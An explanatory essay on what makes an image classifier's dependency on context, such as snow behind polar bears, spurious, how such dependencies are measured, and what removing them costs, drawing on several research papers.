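Suppose an auditor replaces the snow behind polar bears with grass and finds that a classifier's score for "polar bear" falls. The classifier then depends on snow, at least in those pictures. The test does not show whether this dependency is a flaw. Researchers disagree about what makes a dependency spurious, and one that they all call spurious may still do little harm.

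### Three meanings of "causal attribute"

Researchers often contrast spurious attributes with causal ones, but "causal" can mean several things. An attribute may cause the model's output, so that changing the snow changes the score. It may cause the label, so that changing the attribute changes the correct answer. Or it may be part of the object, as fur is part of a bear. An attribute can be causal in one of these senses and not another. For example, snow causes the output of the classifier above but isn't part of a bear, while a classifier may ignore a bear's claws.

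The idea that attributes cause the label does not fit photographs well. A photograph shows white fur because a polar bear stood in front of the camera, so the animal causes the visible fur. Dyeing the fur brown would not change the bear's species. If the label names the animal that was there, no visible attribute affects it, and white fur is no more a cause of the label than snow is.

The idea that an image's attributes cause its label makes more sense when a person assigns the label after looking at the image, because the pixels then do cause the label. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) notes that many real datasets get their labels this way. The idea would not work for a medical scan whose label comes from a biopsy.

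### Part of the object

*Salient ImageNet* treats an attribute as spurious if it is not part of the object's definition. By this standard, snow is spurious for "polar bear" and road for "truck", and no measurement is needed to decide this. The instructions to the crowd workers similarly said that a tree branch is not part of a bird and graffiti is not part of a freight car.

Singla and Feizi chose this wording after an earlier one failed. They first told workers that an attribute was spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because people can still recognise a dog without its limbs. Asking whether limbs are part of a dog gives the answer the researchers wanted, that limbs are not spurious.

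The new wording also produces odd results. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", workers placed all five of the features they saw for each class outside the object. But people recognise a space bar largely by its place among the other keys, and a classifier that ignored the rest of the keyboard would have little to use except a strip of plastic.

### Effect on the label

Kumar and colleagues call an attribute spurious if it has no causal effect on the label. When annotators work from the picture alone, the distribution of labels after someone sets the attribute *A* to a chosen value is

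P(label | do(*A*)) = Σ P(label | picture) · P(picture | do(*A*)),

where the sum runs over all pictures. The first factor describes how annotators label a given picture, and the second describes which pictures result from setting the attribute. If annotators write "polar bear" for 98% of bears on snow and 97% of the same bears on grass, the effect of snow is 0.01.

The formula requires edited pictures and a good estimate of how annotators would label them. That estimate is hard to get from the training data. If every polar bear in the data stands on snow, nothing in the data shows how people would label one on grass, and a model trained to imitate the annotators may learn the same dependency the auditor is investigating. Having people label the edited pictures would avoid this.

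Kumar and colleagues also describe a case in which the auditor needs no edited pictures. The auditor must then have a record of every attribute that affects the label. If an unrecorded attribute also affects it, the data may not determine the effects of the recorded ones. Since nobody usually knows how the labels really came about, their method estimates the effects anyway and tries to tolerate mistakes. It trains the classifier with the penalty

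[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) − effect]²,

where *x* and *x*′ are two versions of an input that differ in one attribute. The classifier's output should therefore change by as much as the label does. This makes spuriousness a matter of degree, with no need for a threshold like the one in Spurious Attribute Probing. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that the method needs only the correct ranking of the effects. They tested it on artificial text, handwritten digits and tweets, so the results say little about photographs of objects in natural scenes.

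Snow is almost spurious by this standard, but so are a dog's legs. Annotators will write "dog" whether or not they can see the legs, because the head and fur are enough. Singla and Feizi's first group of workers gave this answer. An object usually has several parts that are each enough to identify it, so removing any one of them may have almost no effect on the label.

A road in the image may be partly causal for the label "truck", even though it is not part of a truck. In a close-up, a realistic scale model can look like a full-sized truck, and an annotator may choose between "truck" and "toy" by whether it stands on a road or a carpet.

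### Triggering the class without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues define spurious and harmful features by what the classifier does. A bird feeder is a correlated feature of "hummingbird" if the two often appear together. It becomes a spurious feature if the classifier associates it with the class, and a harmful one if the feeder alone is enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird". They don't regard every spurious feature as harmful, since people also use context to become more confident.

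A dependency can do harm in two ways. The classifier may assign a class to pictures that show no object of that class, as when it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". Or it may confuse two classes that share a feature more common in one of them. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". The feeder causes both kinds of harm, because some pictures of bees on a feeder are also labeled "hummingbird" although "bee" is one of the available classes. In the training data, the feeder is fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

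To apply this standard to snow and road, the auditor has to show the classifier an empty snowfield and an empty road. The result depends on the classifier and its list of classes. A classifier with no "snowfield" class still has to assign the empty snowfield to some class, and "polar bear" may be the best one available.

This definition of harm leaves out the polar bear on grass that the classifier fails to recognise. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, focus on such misses. They compare the accuracy on pictures of a class that show an attribute with the accuracy on pictures of the same class that don't:

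score = tanh |log(accuracy with / accuracy without)|.

If the classifier recognises 95% of polar bears on snow and 70% of those elsewhere, snow gets a score of about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the definition in *Salient ImageNet*, this score doesn't distinguish scenery from parts of the object. If a classifier often misses trucks whose wheels are hidden, "wheels" would also get a high score. The accuracies come from the training pictures, so a network that classifies all of those correctly scores zero for every attribute, whatever it depends on.

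### Whether spuriousness depends on purpose

Bell and Wang argue that researchers rarely use a fixed definition of spuriousness. They examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) described it in causal terms. The others gave more practical reasons for objecting to a correlation, and some gave several. The reasons were that the correlation would not hold in new data (44% of the papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%), or was one a person would not use (18%).

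Bell and Wang argue that each of these reasons depends on a choice that the data cannot determine. For example, one photograph in the ImageNet class "tench", a kind of fish, shows an angler proudly holding up a catch. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the label is "tench" and ImageNet has no class for anglers, though the angler would surely see themselves as part of what the photograph shows.

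A standard that requires correlations to hold in new data has to specify which data, because no correlation holds in every possible collection. Wheels would not help identify mountain bikes in a collection of bikes with their wheels removed, yet nobody calls wheels spurious. A standard based on how people see has to specify which people, since some findings about visual perception differ between societies. Such a standard also conflicts with the common aim of building systems that outperform people.

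Even a real and stable correlation can be unacceptable, and Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". Their example is a filter for toxic comments. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so a mention of such a group is evidence that a comment is toxic. But a filter that uses this evidence will also penalise innocent comments that mention the group.

Using snow to recognise polar bears illustrates this view. Someone sorting a lifetime of holiday photographs has little reason to object if snow helps to find the bears, but a biologist counting bears on an Arctic coast does, because the classifier would miss bears when the snow melts in summer. Similarly, road may be a helpful clue for finding trucks in a haulage company's archive, but a driver-assistance system must also recognise a truck that has rolled into a field. Tian and colleagues accept part of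 this argument, noting that one collection may show vehicles on highways and another in parking lots, so the spurious attributes of "vehicle" differ between the two.

One objection to defining "spurious" by a model's intended use is that, without a fixed standard, an audit cannot be wrong. An auditor who flags a dependency on snow can always say that it goes against the intended use, and a developer who wants to dismiss the finding can describe the use differently. No experiment could settle the dispute. If anyone can call any dependency spurious, the developer also can't use the label to decide what to repair.

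The objection is strong against a standard chosen after the results are in, but not against one that is based on the classifier's purpose and fixed beforehand. The biologist could require the classifier to find at least 90% of bears on bare ground and to report a bear in no more than 1% of empty snowfields. Another auditor could then check whether it passes. Bell and Wang themselves ask for standards to be explicit in this way, and they cite a proposal to have developers, users and other parties with different interests define the tests. Their argument also doesn't make the dependency itself a matter of opinion, because whether the "polar bear" score falls when the snow is removed doesn't depend on what anyone wants the classifier for.

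### How much harm spurious dependencies do

For each of 232 classes in *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi multiplied each internal feature's average activity by its weight for the class and kept the five features with the largest products. Workers judged at least one of the five spurious in 93 of the classes. For each feature, the researchers then took the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most and added random noise to the region where it was active. They used noise rather than blacking out the region because networks have not trained on pictures with black patches, so the patch itself might cause an error.

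Without added noise, a standard network classified 95.4% of "drake" images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Averaged over all classes, however, noise lowered accuracy about as much in spurious regions as in core ones, for all four networks tested. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two. Noise may also disturb a network wherever it falls, but that can't explain why accuracy on drakes fell so much more with noise on the spurious regions than with noise on the bird.

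In four of their examples, the spurious feature had the largest product of weight and activity of any feature for its class. Adding noise to that feature reduced the number of pictures the network classified correctly by a net 1 of 65 for "bullet train", 2 for "red-breasted merganser", 3 for "jellyfish" and 18 for "hippopotamus". The effect of the top-ranked feature therefore ranged from almost none to large. Part of the reason may be that the weights came from a specially trained robust network, while the noise test used a standard one.

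Neuhaus and colleagues criticise this test because noise does not show whether the feature alone can trigger the class. They found 322 spurious features in 230 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For 100 of these features, they compared photographs of the class with photographs that show only the feature, without the class object. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of the class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen photograph without the object. A perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1.

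ConvNeXt-L, a large network trained only on ImageNet, had an average AUC of 0.803, so the picture without the object got the higher score in about a fifth of the comparisons. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised the AUC to 0.910. This version has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so the network could learn to treat them as separate objects. Training on still larger collections, including those used for CLIP, did not clearly improve the AUC further. The differences between networks are more informative than the AUC values themselves, because the researchers selected photographs that fool classifiers.

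In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automatically sorted the errors that 962 classifiers made on ordinary test pictures. They counted an error as a spurious correlation if the predicted object was absent but tends to appear with an object that was present, and if no milder explanation applied. For example, one classifier answered "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and a mountain. They estimate that in the most accurate models, up to 15% of errors on man-made objects were of this kind.

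If a model got 95% of these pictures right, 15% of its errors would be only 0.75% of the pictures. The method also misses a good deal, because it leaves out objects that a classifier fails to recognise when their usual scenery is absent, and it can't attribute errors to snow or road, which are not ImageNet classes.

Attributing errors to spurious correlations is also uncertain. For one model, a panel of experts had already assigned a cause to 378 errors by hand. The experts attributed 52 of these to spurious correlations and the automatic method attributed 31, but only 7 errors were in both groups. Neither the experts nor the method tested these attributions by changing the pictures. The 15% figure is therefore a rough guide to how often errors fit the pattern, and it does not establish what caused them.

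*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests models that answer questions about pictures. It starts from GPT-4o's mistakes on existing benchmarks and uses annotation and generated pictures to identify those caused by spurious correlations. This gave 124 types of correlation, each with one real and ten generated multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. Training on generated examples that emphasise such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and this figure apparently includes correlations that had not appeared in the training.

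The 37.1% score is low partly by design, because the questions were based on one leading model's errors. It shows that many models shared these weaknesses in mid-2025, but not how often the weaknesses caused errors in ordinary use. It also can't be applied to the models of late 2026. The gain from training is perhaps more useful, because it suggests that the models could answer these questions without the shortcut.

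### How the same attribute can help and hurt

An appendix to *Salient ImageNet* defines a spurious attribute more formally as one that adds no information about the label once the core attributes are known. Snow, for example, adds nothing if we already know everything about the animal. But if a photograph shows only a pale shape in the distance, snow is useful evidence.

Suppose a classifier has to tell polar bears from Samoyeds, which are large white dogs, and sees equally many of each. In 80% of the pictures the animal is clear enough to identify, and in the other 20% it could be either. In a familiar collection, 90% of the bears and 20% of the dogs are on snow. In a new collection from zoos and parks, only 10% of the bears are on snow, and the dogs are as before. Three classifiers would have these accuracies:

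| Classifier | Familiar collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| ignores snow | 90% | 90% |
| uses snow only when the animal is unclear | 97% | 89% |
| uses only snow | 85% | 45% |

The classifier that uses snow to settle doubtful cases gains seven points in the familiar collection and loses only one in the new one. The classifier that uses only snow does worse than guessing in the new collection. An audit that checks only whether a classifier depends on snow would flag both. The harm depends on how far snow can outweigh the evidence from the animal itself and on how often the usual link between snow and the animal fails to hold.

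Tian and colleagues report a similar contrast for real pictures. PromptSRC, a method for adapting CLIP, got 72.46% on the ImageNet test set and 63.06% on the counter group, which leaves out pictures with the flagged attributes. On photographs of aircraft, the figures were 39.72% and 21.35%. Training against the flagged attributes raised accuracy on the aircraft counter group to 26.43% but lowered it very slightly on the full test, to 39.54%. (The two groups may differ in more than scenery.)

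Their test without any training shows the benefit of scenery more directly. Two methods, DCLIP and CuPL, improve CLIP's accuracy by adding attributes written by a language model to the class names. Tian and colleagues deleted the attributes they had identified as spurious and averaged the results over seven datasets:

| Method | All attributes | Spurious ones deleted |
|---|---|---|
| DCLIP | 66.58% | 65.83% |
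| CuPL | 67.69% | 66.79% |

CLIP with class names alone got 65.42%, so deleting the attributes removed about two thirds of DCLIP's gain over plain CLIP and about two fifths of CuPL's. Accuracy fell on every dataset for both methods. The running text of the paper gives lower averages, 63.23% to 62.49% and 64.34% to 63.45%, but the drops are nearly the same.

Tian and colleagues think these attributes amplify a bias that CLIP already has, and that this helps on natural pictures. If most polar bears in a test set are on snow, a description that mentions snow will match them better. The same kind of deletion raised accuracy on new categories when they adapted CLIP to a handful of pictures, perhaps because that training ties the model too closely to the scenery in them.

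Of the seven results, the one on ImageNet-A fits the explanation less well. Deleting the attributes lowered accuracy there too, from 49.88% to 49.30% for DCLIP and from 50.14% to 49.28% for CuPL. Scenery might be expected to help less on ImageNet-A, because its unaltered photographs were chosen for misleading classifiers. As with the earlier deletions, the shorter descriptions may account for part of the drop.

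### What it costs to remove a dependency

Neuhaus and colleagues tried a repair called SpuFix, which needs no retraining. It splits a class score into contributions from different patterns of internal features and sets a spurious pattern's contribution to zero whenever it would raise the score.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
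| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, larger pre-training | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The accurate models lost almost no accuracy, though they also had less to gain. Neuhaus and colleagues regard the robust ResNet-50's small loss of accuracy as a good sign, because in some test pictures of classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", cropping had removed the object and the network had been getting the right answer from the surroundings.

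Removing a spurious feature can do more harm when it changes what a model learns. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied linear models with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly in such models, and removing a feature changes which set training produces. They prove that this can lower accuracy even in balanced data, where every label appears equally often with every spurious feature.

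An invented example shows how a feature that looks useless can help. Suppose the right score for "polar bear" is the shape score plus the fur score, and in familiar pictures the snow score equals that sum. The only training picture has a shape score of 1, a fur score of 0 and a snow score of 1, so the right score is 1. If training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, shape and snow each get a weight of 0.5 and fur gets 0. If the snow score is left out of the model, shape gets a weight of 1 and fur still gets 0.

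| New picture | Right score | With snow feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur only, usual snow | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| shape only, no snow | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing the snow feature improves the score for the bear without snow but worsens the other score, because the training picture contained no information about fur and snow had partly made up for that.

Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can also make a model more susceptible to other spurious features. A model that can no longer use "snow", for example, may rely more on "ice". For this reason, Zheng and colleagues repeat their search for spurious attributes after each round of training.

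Khani and Liang report that robust self-training can remove spurious features without lowering overall accuracy. A model that still uses the spurious feature assigns labels to additional unlabelled examples, and a second model learns from them without that feature. In the invented example, the first model would give the picture with only fur a score of 0.5. A second model that learns from this picture and the original one would give shape a weight of 1 and fur a weight of 0.5. It would then score the first new picture 0.5, as accurately as the model with snow did, and the second 1, as accurately as the model without snow.
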